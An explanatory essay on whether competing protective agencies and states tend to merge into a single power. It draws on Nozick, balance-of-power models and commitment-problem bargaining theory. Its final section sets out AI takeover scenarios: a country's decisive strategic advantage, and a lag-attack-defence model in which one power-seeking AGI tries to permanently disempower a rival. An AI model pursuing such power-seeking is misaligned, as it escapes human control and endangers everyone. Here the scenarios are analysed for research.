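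The agencies in Nozick's story could prevent any single member from emptying the court by having a majority appoint the judges, or by letting judges serve until someone replaces them. The strongest member might still ignore the court.

In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators from a shared pool of ten. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. By the summer of 2025 it covered more than fifty of the World Trade Organization's 166 members, counting the countries of the European Union separately. Its arbitrators had decided only two appeals by then, one about Colombian duties on frozen fries and one, which went largely against China, about Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The United States and India had not joined,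 so rulings under the arrangement did not bind them.

So a federation can lose its most powerful member and carry on among the rest. The comparison with protective agencies is limited, because the members of the World Trade Organization are territorial states of very unequal strength, and they retaliate with tariffs instead of guards. It helps us judge whether a court can work without a superior, but we can learn little from it about whether evenly matched firms in the same villages would create a court.

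### From agreements to one system

Nozick inferred from the agencies' agreement that they would have "one unified federal judicial system", and Rothbard rejected the inference. He accepted that agencies would agree on arbitrators but denied that such agreements create a single system. He argued that there might be thousands of appeals judges and no supreme court, since every dispute has two parties and needs only one person to decide between them. The United States already had over 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote. He added that several courts competed for customers at the medieval fairs of Champagne, and that numerous jurists and protection agencies competed in Ireland for a thousand years without any of them becoming dominant.

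The history is weaker support than he thought. By his own account, nobles and the Church ran some of the courts at the fairs, and both had power that didn't depend on pleasing merchants. Some disputes also involve more than two parties. A reader of Caplan's Econlib piece asked about a dam that fails and floods several farms. If five farmers use five agencies, and each agency has its own arbitrator with the dam's owner, the five rulings together may award more money than he has, and somebody must then decide who gets paid first. The same reader asked who writes the rule that two courts' agreement is final. Their agreement doesn't bind an agency that hasn't accepted that rule.

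These cases call for common rules in some places, but the rules can be quite minimal. Ten agencies can cover every possible dispute between them with 45 contracts, one for each pair, and a further agreement about bankrupt defendants. This arrangement counts as one system if that requires only a settled way of ending each dispute, but not if it requires someone with final authority over the whole area. Nozick needs the stronger sense to get something like a state, but his argument supports only the weaker one, except where the agencies' bargains depend on each other, as they do in the circle.

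He also treated a federation as if it were a single dominant agency. Essential Scholars (2023) go further and describe federation as a merger that firms make for efficiency or to avoid expensive conflict. But merged firms have one owner and one price list. James Dale Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a reply in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, compared federated agencies to telephone companies that serve the same town. They may connect their lines so that their customers can call each other, but they still compete in rates, services and technology, and none can charge a monopoly price. Davidson also expected some firms to specialise, for example in protecting long-haul truckers or owners of valuable gems. All of them might share an appeals body much like a Better Business Bureau, an American association that handles complaints against local firms.

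Roy Childs (1977), in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, argued, as Rothbard reports it, that lumping all protective services together as one monopoly makes no more sense than saying that all the growers on the market have a monopoly of food. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, agreed and called Nozick's usage "an abuse of language".

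The monopoly that makes a state is over permission to use force. If federated agencies stopped everyone in the area from enforcing rights in ways they had not approved, they would have a monopoly of the kind Nozick cared about, even though the critics are right that they would still compete on price. The analogies to farmers and telephone companies leave out this disputed power, because farmers as a group do not decide who may grow wheat, and telephone companies that connect their lines don't forbid anyone to build another.

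Sharing a court does not by itself give the agencies a monopoly on authorizing force. Nozick wrote that a state must announce that it will punish anyone it finds using force without its permission, subject to qualifications about cost and proof. Sanders pointed out that a federation has made no such announcement and has so far only settled disputes between pairs of clients as they came up. Nozick knew this, and he tried to show how the monopoly arises in his later argument about risky procedures.

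Rothbard objected that Nozick's conclusion is true by definition if every agreement to arbitrate between a dominant agency and the remaining outsiders counts as joining one system. People could then never settle disputes peacefully without moving towards a state. This is a fair objection to how Nozick labels these agreements, but it leaves open what the federation would do to an outsider who refused to arbitrate.

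How much this weakens Nozick's argument depends on what he was trying to prove. Sanders conceded that Nozick needs to show only that a state *could* arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren distinguishes this from the claim that a state *would* have arisen from a state of nature in which nobody did wrong, a claim that might justify actual minimal states. A lasting network of competing firms that never became a state would refute the claim that a state would have arisen, but not the claim that one could, because one firm might have become dominant elsewhere.

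### Who enforces, who may leave and whom it binds

Nozick thought that people use the state's courts mainly because only the state can enforce a judgment against an unwilling party, and it lets nobody else enforce another system's judgments. No one has that exclusive power in a federation that relies on jurisdiction rules, arbitration or a standing court without guards. Each agency makes its own clients comply, and the agency itself complies because it would otherwise risk losing the peace with the others. Mack describes Nozick's dominant agency as having a monopoly in fact but not by right. Every agency may judge other people's procedures, but only the dominant one is strong enough to act on its own judgment. No agency is that strong in a federation of evenly matched agencies, so Mack's description fits them only when they act together against somebody else.

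A client of a federated agency can change firms without moving, which makes him better off than most clients under territorial division. If all the firms use the same standing court, though, he can choose his guards and fees but not his final judge. In Rothbard's version he has more choice, because he can look for an agency whose arbitrators he trusts.

Agencies can leave too, and they keep their guards when they go. If the other members would stop them by force, the federation is more like a state than a treaty. The United States fought a civil war to stop its southern members from leaving. The European Union, which has a standing court but no army of its own, let Britain leave in 2020. A federation of protective agencies could be like either under Nozick's description of the agreement. Members that would force an agency to stay have given up the independence that Davidson and Rothbard emphasised,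 even if each still has its own owners and customers.

The treatment of outsiders is the most important test, because outsiders have agreed to nothing. On Mack's reading, Nozick sorts outside agencies by the risk that their procedures pose to the dominant agency's clients. The dominant agency must leave the safe ones alone, may suppress the very dangerous ones without compensation, and may stop those in between if it compensates them. Some outside agencies may be perfectly reliable but unable to prove it. The dominant agency may demand evidence, inspect their procedures and forbid any that it judges too risky. Mack concludes that an agency under this supervision becomes in effect a dependent affiliate.

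If a federation may do this, an outsider can end up living under the shared court's standards without any say in them. This is where a federation comes to resemble a state. However, outsiders may still take quarrels among themselves to whomever they like. Rothbard asked what right a dominant agency has to forbid this, and Nozick did not claim that it has one. He wrote, in a passage that Warren quotes, that the agency's domain "does not extend to quarrels of nonclients among themselves", and he thought that a state could allow the same thing.

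Compensating outsiders raises a problem for a federation that a single dominant agency doesn't have. Davidson argued that a firm in a competitive federation would not protect strangers at its own expense, because it would have to charge its customers more than its rivals do. If the member agencies forbid an outsider to enforce his own rights, Nozick requires them to protect him. Every member benefits from the ban, but each would prefer that another paid for the protection. They could share the cost through a levy, but someone would have to collect it from members who are slow to pay. A federation that took Nozick's duty seriously would therefore have a reason to acquire a treasury and perhaps guards.

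Agencies might also use this power over outsiders to run a cartel. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen worried that agencies able to punish a member for ignoring a common ruling could also punish it for charging less than an agreed price, or could keep new firms out. They would only have to refuse to settle disputes with the firm, whose clients would then face a fight in every quarrel. David Friedman, the author of *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), replied that agencies can arbitrate through contracts between pairs of firms, each of which benefits both partners without help from the rest of the industry. A cartel needs the whole group to act against its own members, since each gains by secretly cutting prices. Friedman's reply works well for ordinary disputes, where the threat of losing peace with one partner is enough to make an agency obey. In the example above,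 that covers rulings of up to 45. Enforcing a ruling that costs an agency 200 requires several others to threaten a boycott together, and agencies that have done this to a firm that won't pay its debts know how to use the same method to enforce agreed prices.

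## Whether several rival powers can last or end in one

A border between two protective agencies may be temporary. If fighting reduces the number of agencies in an area until one system remains, the same process could continue between areas until one power rules the world. This argument assumes that conflict between armed neighbours usually leaves fewer of them, that states treat one another much as agencies do, and that nothing stops the process while several powers remain.

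*Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution* gives a simple form of the idea. If N villages fuse into a chiefdom, N chiefdoms into a simple state and N simple states into a complex one, conflict and subjection may work in essentially the same way at every level. If N is ten, six rounds of fusion would turn a million villages into a single state.

### The falling number of states

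Fighting consolidates people where the losers cannot move away, as the anthropologist Robert Carneiro explained in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture. The Kuikuru of central Brazil, whom he had studied, lived in one independent village of about 145 people. Villages in Amazonia fought one another, but the losers could clear new forest elsewhere and farm there just as well. On the coast of Peru, villages lay in short river valleys enclosed by desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit. Victorious villages grew into chiefdoms, and the chiefdoms that conquered their neighbours grew into kingdoms.

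Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates, and on islands such as Tahiti and Hawaii. His explanation fits the scaling argument because a state that loses a war has no empty land to move to.

He estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, the most there have ever been, and counted 193 in 2005. He thought the trend would end in the political unification of the world if it continued. At a constant rate of decline, the number would halve about every 310 years and reach one around 4350.

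*Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, uses an "effective number" of states, which gives more weight to large states, whereas a simple count treats China and Monaco alike. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's area or population. Four equal states give 4, while one state with 97 per cent and three with 1 per cent each give about 1.06. Over 5,000 years, the effective number fell from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Taagepera's curves reach a single state around the year 4000.

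Other projected dates for a single world state range from 2300 to about 5000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) projects about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. A book note from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives 4616 for a similar projection and repeats the book's warning that prediction is difficult. In an interview printed with his lecture, Carneiro expected a world state to take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands", although *State Origins* reports that he elsewhere predicted one by 2300.

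The early figures are rough guesses, but even a perfect record would not show whether several powers can last. If the trend continued indefinitely, it would predict fewer than one state, so it must end at some point. We can't tell from the trend alone whether it will end at one state, two or twenty. We would also need to explain why the last few powers would or would not absorb one another.

### Why Wendt expects a world state

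In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt offered such a reason. He defined a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, as long as a common authority made binding decisions about force. This arrangement is closer to a federation whose members can no longer leave or fight than to the victory of one agency over the others.

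Wendt expected two pressures to produce a world state. States that fear one another compete in weapons, which makes war between equals increasingly destructive. People and groups also want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights and a standing of their own.

Wendt described five stages leading to a world state. States begin as enemies that recognise no rights in each other. They then accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, later agree to settle their disputes peacefully, and after that promise to defend one another against any attacker. Wendt thought even this collective security would not last, because a member could leave and rearm, and every state would still decide for itself whom it may kill. In the fifth stage, a world state takes that decision away from individual states.

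In this theory, conquest is not a quick way to create a lasting single power, because a conqueror who denies people recognition gives them a reason to break away. If they succeed, there are several powers again. Carneiro described the same weakness on a smaller scale. When Spaniards visited Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, in 1560, one of the chiefdoms it had conquered had stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, guarded against this by replacing the lesser chiefs with his own relatives.

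Empires broke up on a far larger scale after 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Most of the new members had been colonies or parts of larger states, though some, such as Switzerland, were already independent. *Global State Formation* argues that decolonisation has partly masked a trend towards larger powers, since each leading state has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans. But the United States has ruled far fewer foreigners than the British Empire did, so its greater size is not obviously a step towards world government.

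Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, counted the new states as evidence for his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and he thought that such peoples needed independence before they could willingly join something larger. That may be true, but he also cited the long fall in the number of states as evidence. If both a rise and a fall support the theory, the number of states can't test it. He also allowed for setbacks and set no date by which progress must outweigh them.

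Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project* that a world state is possible but not inevitable, because people can choose otherwise. The objection is strongest against the last stage, where the choice belongs to the most powerful states. Wendt admitted that the great powers are probably the main obstacle and have the least to gain. He answered that weapons will spread, small states and armed groups will become able to threaten the great powers, and rational great powers will then prefer a common authority to a world of growing threats. But they might just as well respond by arming themselves more heavily or by trying to keep the weapons from spreading. Wendt's explanation of why empires fall apart is much stronger than his explanation of why great powers would give up their independence.

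### How states differ from protective agencies

In Nozick's declining spiral, customers leave a protective agency that keeps losing to its rivals. Weak states do not lose their taxpayers this way. Belgians, for example, do not become French because France has the stronger army. States can therefore consolidate only when one conquers another or they agree to merge.

Nuclear weapons have made war between states far more dangerous. Wendt drew on Daniel Deudney, who compared states in the nuclear age to eggs because missiles can cross any frontier and destroy a country in one blow. Distance protected the weaker side in Boulding's model, but it now gives little protection against such an attack. However, Wendt also drew on the philosopher Gregory Kavka's point that an attacker who expects retaliation cannot expect to survive either. He accepted that states may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off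 to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

A weapon that reaches everywhere produces a single ruler only if its owner can use it and survive. Deterrence protects only the states that can retaliate or have an ally that will. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others rely on alliances, distance, their own armies or the restraint of their neighbours.

The political scientist Alfred Cuzán (1979), in *Do We Ever Really Get Out of Anarchy?*, gave a reason to doubt that rivals without a judge above them must eventually fight until one wins. A government judges disputes between its citizens, but nobody above the people who govern judges the disputes between them. Cuzán concluded that they remain in anarchy with one another and that escape from anarchy is impossible.

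*Revisiting "Do We Ever Really Get Out of Anarchy?"* (Cuzán, 2010) illustrates this with a case from Massachusetts. The state's highest court ruled in December 2006 that legislators had a constitutional duty to vote on a proposed amendment, but added that it had no remedy if they refused. They voted a few days later anyway. Cuzán also compares medieval Venice and Florence, which both divided power among several bodies. Florence had frequent revolutions and purges, while Venice was very stable. Following the historian S. E. Finer, he attributes the difference more to the restraint of Venice's ruling families than to its institutions.

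Cuzán was writing about people inside one government, but states have no judge above them either. Paul Birch, in *Anarcho-Capitalism Dissolves into City States*, remarked that the world's nation states already form a "polycentric" legal order, one with many centres, though he thought it neither just nor what anarchists want. If the lack of a judge were enough to produce a single ruler, every government with separated powers would have become a dictatorship. Even in a world state, the generals and ministers would have nobody above them. Anarchy therefore need not end in one power, but any particular anarchy still could. Rival states usually have much less in common than the Venetian nobles, who shared a city and a republic.

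### Why weaker powers combine

The remaining premise is that nothing stops the process while several powers survive. Balancing, in which weaker powers combine against the strongest, could stop it. Suppose A has 40 units of strength, B has 35 and C has 25. If A conquers C and keeps its resources, A will have 65 and B will be its next target. So B has a reason to defend C, even if B dislikes C and has no quarrel with A.

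Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose formalized this reasoning in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In their basic model, states divide a fixed stock of resources, and a coalition with more than half of it is certain to win and can take everything the losers have. States can give resources to one another. A state is "essential" if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Niou and his colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, every state survives if and only if every state is essential.

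In the example, any two of the three have more than half, so all three are essential. Suppose A and B still threaten to divide C between them. C can offer A 10 units to stay out, which would bring A to exactly 50. A has good reason to accept, because it gains without a fight and nobody can then defeat it. After that, A cannot win alone, and neither B nor C will help it, because any further gain would take A past half and let it absorb them both. C therefore stays independent, with 10 fewer units.

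The result protects states that others need, which are not always the larger ones. If four states have 40, 25, 20 and 15 units, the smallest can join the largest to make 55, more than half the total, so it is essential and survives. If they have 28, 28, 28 and 16, any two of the large states have a majority without the small one, and it can't give a single large state a majority. The three can safely divide it up, even though it is slightly stronger than the smallest state in the first case. Conflict reduces the number of powers from four to three, but it stops once the large states have divided the fourth equally, because each of them is then essential. For the same reason, the three agencies in a circle did not destroy one another.

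Balancing works only if it begins early enough. Once A has 51 units in this model, the others combined are too weak to stop it. Real states have no agreed measure of strength and may not notice the danger in time. Each would also prefer to let the others do the fighting, which is the collective action problem that Hausken added to Hirshleifer's account of anarchy. If the outcome of a war is uncertain, a state may instead join the stronger side in the hope of a share of the gains.

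Both outcomes have occurred. Coalitions defeated Napoleon after several failed attempts, leaving Europe with multiple great powers. In China, alliances against the state of Qin repeatedly collapsed, and by 221 BC Qin had conquered its six main rivals. China tended to reunite after later divisions, while Europe stayed divided. The biologist and geographer Jared Diamond attributed the difference to Europe's more broken terrain. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020) studied this explanation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, using a model with detailed data on terrain and the location of productive farmland. If geography matters much, then mountains and seas, as well as diplomacy, helped maintain Europe's balance, and alliances might fail more often where the land gives the weaker side less help.

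### When only two powers remain

When there are only two powers, neither can recruit an ally against the other. In the model of Niou and his colleagues, both survive only if each has exactly half of the units, since a state with 51 defeats a state with 49 and takes everything. Three powers can all survive a shift that would eliminate one of two. If A takes 5 units from B in the three-way example, the shares become 45, 30 and 25, and any two states can still defeat the third.

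Real rivals are less vulnerable than those in this model. Distance or strong defences can save the weaker side, as in Boulding's and Hirshleifer's models, and so can the ability to retaliate. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that two great powers are more stable than several, because each knows whom to watch, and neither can leave others to contain its rival or depend on an ally that might desert it. Two powers may well blunder into fewer wars, but the model concerns a different danger, which is that if one of them falls far behind, no third power can restore the balance.

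The Cold War fits both views to some extent. The two superpowers never fought each other directly in over forty years, and their rivalry ended when the Soviet Union broke up from within. But the United States did not take over the world. Fifteen states replaced the Soviet Union, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons.

Balancing can itself reduce the number of powers to two. Wendt expected small and middle-sized states to federate to balance the great powers, which would create new great powers. If coalitions become permanent unions, the third parties that balancing depends on disappear. In his 2015 talk, Wendt doubted that the last two states could keep balancing each other forever.

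Rival powers might also merge peacefully. Econlib gives the usual anarchist reply to this worry about protective agencies, that firms could plausibly merge into one monopoly if the market has room for three but not if it has room for ten thousand. The number of great powers is much closer to three. But the owners of a firm can take their money and leave, whereas a government that hands over its army has to live under its former rival with only a promise to protect it.

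### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

Because war is destructive, there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave several reasons why states sometimes fail to find one. One was the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that several seemingly unrelated explanations of war all depend on large, rapid shifts in power.

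Suppose that A and B share a flow of 1 per period. War would permanently destroy a fraction c of the flow, and the winner would take the rest from then on. B would win a war now with probability p, and a war from next period on with probability p + Δ. Both sides value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, so a permanent flow of 1 is worth 1/(1 − δ).

If A attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − c)/(1 − δ).

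If A waits, the most that B can give it this period is the whole flow, which is 1. From next period, B can expect (p + Δ)(1 − c)/(1 − δ) from fighting and will accept no less. A can keep at most what remains, so waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − c)]/(1 − δ).

A will attack if attacking is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives the condition

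(1 − c)[1 − p + δ(p + Δ)] > 1.

When this condition holds, no bargain prevents war now. B would promise to stay generous after it grows strong, but A knows that B will then have no reason to keep the promise and that no court can enforce it.

Let B's chance of winning today be 0.3 and let δ be 0.9. The table gives the future chance above which A attacks.

| Share of the flow that war destroys (c) | B's future chance of winning that brings war |
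|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.46 |
| 0.2 | above 0.61 |
| 0.3 | above 0.81 |
| 0.4 | none |

The whole flow is worth 10 over time, or 8 after a war that destroys a fifth of it. If A attacks now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. If A waits, B's chance of winning will rise to 0.7, and B will be able to insist on 5.6 from next period, leaving A 4.4. Even if B gives up the whole flow today, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4.4, or about 5, to A. A therefore attacks, although it has no wish to expand and B has done nothing yet. If war would destroy two-fifths of the flow, A would wait even if B were certain to win later.

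The speed of the rise matters as well as its size. Suppose B's chance of winning still rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but by 0.1 in each of four periods. B can let A have the whole flow for those four periods before claiming its 5.6. This arrangement is worth about 6.3 to A, more than the 5.6 it could get by attacking. B also does better by waiting than by fighting at any point during the rise, so the peace holds. An agreement to grow more slowly could therefore prevent a war that no promise about later behaviour could, provided that A can check whether B is keeping to it.

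To have a reason to attack, A must also expect B to grow stronger. If B's strength jumps without warning, A has to accept a worse bargain, but by then attacking is no longer attractive. When A is unsure whether B's chance of winning will jump to 0.7 or stay at 0.3, it attacks only if it considers the jump at least 78 per cent likely.

A third power can help keep the peace before it does any fighting. If A trusts C to join it once B becomes dangerous, and this would hold B's chance of victory to 0.55, A can wait rather than attack B early. With only two powers, A has no ally to count on. Shifts in power are therefore most likely to destroy a balance when they are large, fast and foreseen, and when war would do little damage.

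Two historical cases roughly fit this. In 1914, some German leaders wanted war with Russia before 1917, by which time they expected its army and railway programmes to make it too strong, though historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States alone had nuclear weapons and knew its monopoly would end, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. An attack would have risked losing much of Western Europe to the Soviet army. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, four years later than it did.

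If war always destroys at least half of the flow, the condition can never hold, because the expression in square brackets is always less than 2. This is the simplest form of the argument for nuclear deterrence, but it holds only if war will be as destructive next period as it is now. Suppose instead that war today would destroy 60 per cent of the flow, and that from next period B will be able to disarm A in one blow, win for certain and lose nothing. Attacking now is worth 2.8 to A and waiting is worth at most 1, so A attacks despite the destruction. If war today would destroy 95 per cent, attacking is worth only 0.35, and A does better to take what it can for one period and then submit. Deterrence then prevents the war, but leaves B as the only power.

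## How advanced AI changes the conditions for balance

In the earlier models, weaker powers survived because distance, an ally or the threat of retaliation stopped the strongest from eliminating them. Some researchers expect advanced AI to remove these obstacles. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as skilled people, and the superintelligence that might follow and far surpass them. A country that developed such AI well before the others might be able to dominate them all.

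### What an AI lead would have to achieve

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a country has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the country must be able to keep its position indefinitely. This matters because leads can run out, as the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did in 1949.

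*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers in such an advantage think a lead in AI could bring world domination. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the best systems build better ones, and the leader pulls further ahead. It then uses its AI to run factories and design weapons, such as missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. Eventually it can disarm its rivals cheaply and shut down their AI programmes, provided it keeps control of its own AI throughout.

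A country could fail at any of these steps, for example by designing superb weapons that take years to build. But a lead of the same length can become more dangerous if AI progress speeds up. Suppose a rival always stays four months behind. The leader's systems are twice as capable as the rival's if AI capability doubles every four months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month. Nobody knows how much military strength a sixteenfold advantage in capability would bring.

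AI may also reduce the protection that distance gives. A cyberattack loses little force crossing an ocean, so its loss-of-strength gradient is close to zero. Distance still gives some protection against soldiers and most drones, because they have to travel to their targets.

### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in a draft paper whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several. In their lag-attack-defence model, two AGIs each seek power, and the first to arrive tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence.

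Each AGI goes through a takeoff, which begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The lag time runs from the start of the first takeoff to the start of the second. Attack time and defence time run from the end of each AGI's own takeoff. The first AGI wins, leaving one power, if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

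The model gives both takeoffs the same length, so takeoff time cancels out and leaves

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose the second AGI starts four months after the first finishes its takeoff, and needs three months to build its defence. The first then has seven months to complete an attack. If the attack takes six months, the first becomes the only power, but if it takes eight, the defence is ready a month earlier and both survive.

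Whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years makes no difference here, but the speed of attack and defence afterwards does. If better AI halves both the eight-month attack and the three-month defence, the attack takes four months. The defence, which still starts four months late, is ready after five and a half, so the first AGI now wins. Faster technology favours the leader whenever attacks take longer than defences, because it shortens both but not the lag. Slowing things down has the opposite effect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a case with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, in which the attack just succeeds because the defence is ready at 101. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready in time, at 126.

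Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. The first AGI wins whenever the attack takes less time than either the lag or the defence alone. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and defences to take about half as long as attacks. This person might assign a probability of 0.91 that the lag is longer than the attack, and 0.01 that only the defence is. The probability of a single power is then at least 0.92. It could be higher, because an attack that is longer than each period alone can still be shorter than the two combined, as the six-month attack is.

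The 0.92 follows from guesses chosen to illustrate the method, and nearly all of it comes from the belief that attacks take days. Someone who thought that beating a well-armed country would take years of building weapons would get a much lower figure. Modest uncertainty also matters. If the lag and defence times in the worked case could each be off by about a month, and the attack time by about two, then the eight-month attack still has roughly a one in three chance of succeeding. (This treats the three errors as independent and normally distributed, with those figures as standard deviations.)

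### What happens when the assumptions change

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions: (1) the first AGI can attack but not defend, while the second can defend but not attack; (2) both act as soon as they can; (3) both know which of them is ahead; (4) there are only two AGIs; (5) an attack succeeds if, and only if, the other side has no finished defence; (6) they meet only once; (7) neither knows what the other has chosen to do; and (8) they cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

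If the leader is free to hold back, its decision depends on how bad failure would be. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 50, and thinks an attack has a 0.92 chance of success. It will attack unless it values failure at −525 or lower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as nuclear retaliation.

Letting the second AGI attack changes little. It starts late, so its attack succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is less than the leader's defence time. If the lag is four months and the attack takes six, the leader would have to take more than ten months to defend itself for the attack to succeed.

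Two rival AGIs become more cautious if neither knows which is ahead, because while one spends time preparing an attack, the other may strike first. Additional rivals also help maintain the balance, since the leader has to beat them all. If it had an independent 0.92 chance of beating each rival, its chance of beating all of them would be 0.78 with three rivals and 0.43 with ten.

Bostrom described a project with a six-month lead in a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast part. In the basic model, only the six-month lag matters, because a finished defence works perfectly however strong the attacker has become. The change of pace also matters if greater relative strength improves a side's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory, as in Hirshleifer's formula. A sixteenfold advantage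 would then give the leader an 80 per cent chance of victory if the decisiveness parameter is 0.5, and 94 per cent if it is 1.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would prevent the conflict, because the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, in which case several powers would be more likely to survive.

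### How far China is behind

The best measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI come from comparing models on tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the leading models. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found two Chinese open models four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks.

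Even if we used these numbers as the lag time in the model, they would settle little. With a defence time of three months, an eight-month attack fails if the lag is four months and succeeds if it is seven.

But neither number measures the model's lag time, which is the time between the arrival of two AGIs that seek power and can act on their own. If a Chinese AI model matches an American one's score after four months, we still don't know when either country will build such an AGI. The real gap could also be larger or smaller than the best open AI models suggest, because American and Chinese companies may both keep stronger ones private.

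The measured gap also depends on how much the leaders reveal. Followers can train on the answers of a model that is on sale and copy methods its developer has described. A company that had just automated its research might stop selling its best model, and followers would then lose this help when they most needed it.

Finally, the second AGI might also be American. Two companies in California could be a few weeks apart, and that lag would determine whether one system defeats the rest, but the lag that matters for the balance between countries is much longer.

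### Growing past everyone else

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how a country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, so the larger economy would grow faster and the ratio would increase. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

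He describes such growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. Suppose two economies of 60 and 40 do not trade with each other, and k is 1/600.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
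| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 10, so physical limits must stop growth from following it before then. Most of the gap opens very late in that period, so for years the smaller country would see little reason for alarm.

Countries do trade, however, and trading partners grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (The ratio of American output to everyone else's could rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3,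 although the American share of world output could not.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson argues that a country with more than half of world output could still survive a break in trade better than its partners, and could use this advantage to demand favourable terms or withdraw from trade gradually.

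Davidson finds the leakage of technology harder to answer. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are in other countries. If a German factory uses American AI to build better robots, the robots and much of the know-how end up in Germany. Washington could forbid the sale, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies tightening its existing controls on exporting AI chips to authoritarian countries.

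The members of such a group might worry about being shut out next. If 51 people out of 100 shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The same fear protects weaker states in the model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear. The fear also disappears if the group is a single country whose government can stop a faction from breaking away.

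A country could also pull ahead by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of them and be no further ahead. But a country that briefly had 90 per cent of world output could claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, and its rivals could not undo this by catching up in technology later. A country could get more than its proportional share if the first to arrive can keep others out, which Davidson leaves open.

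Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a temporary monopoly on the best AI and would have to turn perhaps $1 trillion of machinery into more than the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. That takes about nine doublings, or nine months if the machines can double their number every month. Davidson originally expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, but he later added that AI might by then be capable enough to make faster doubling more plausible.

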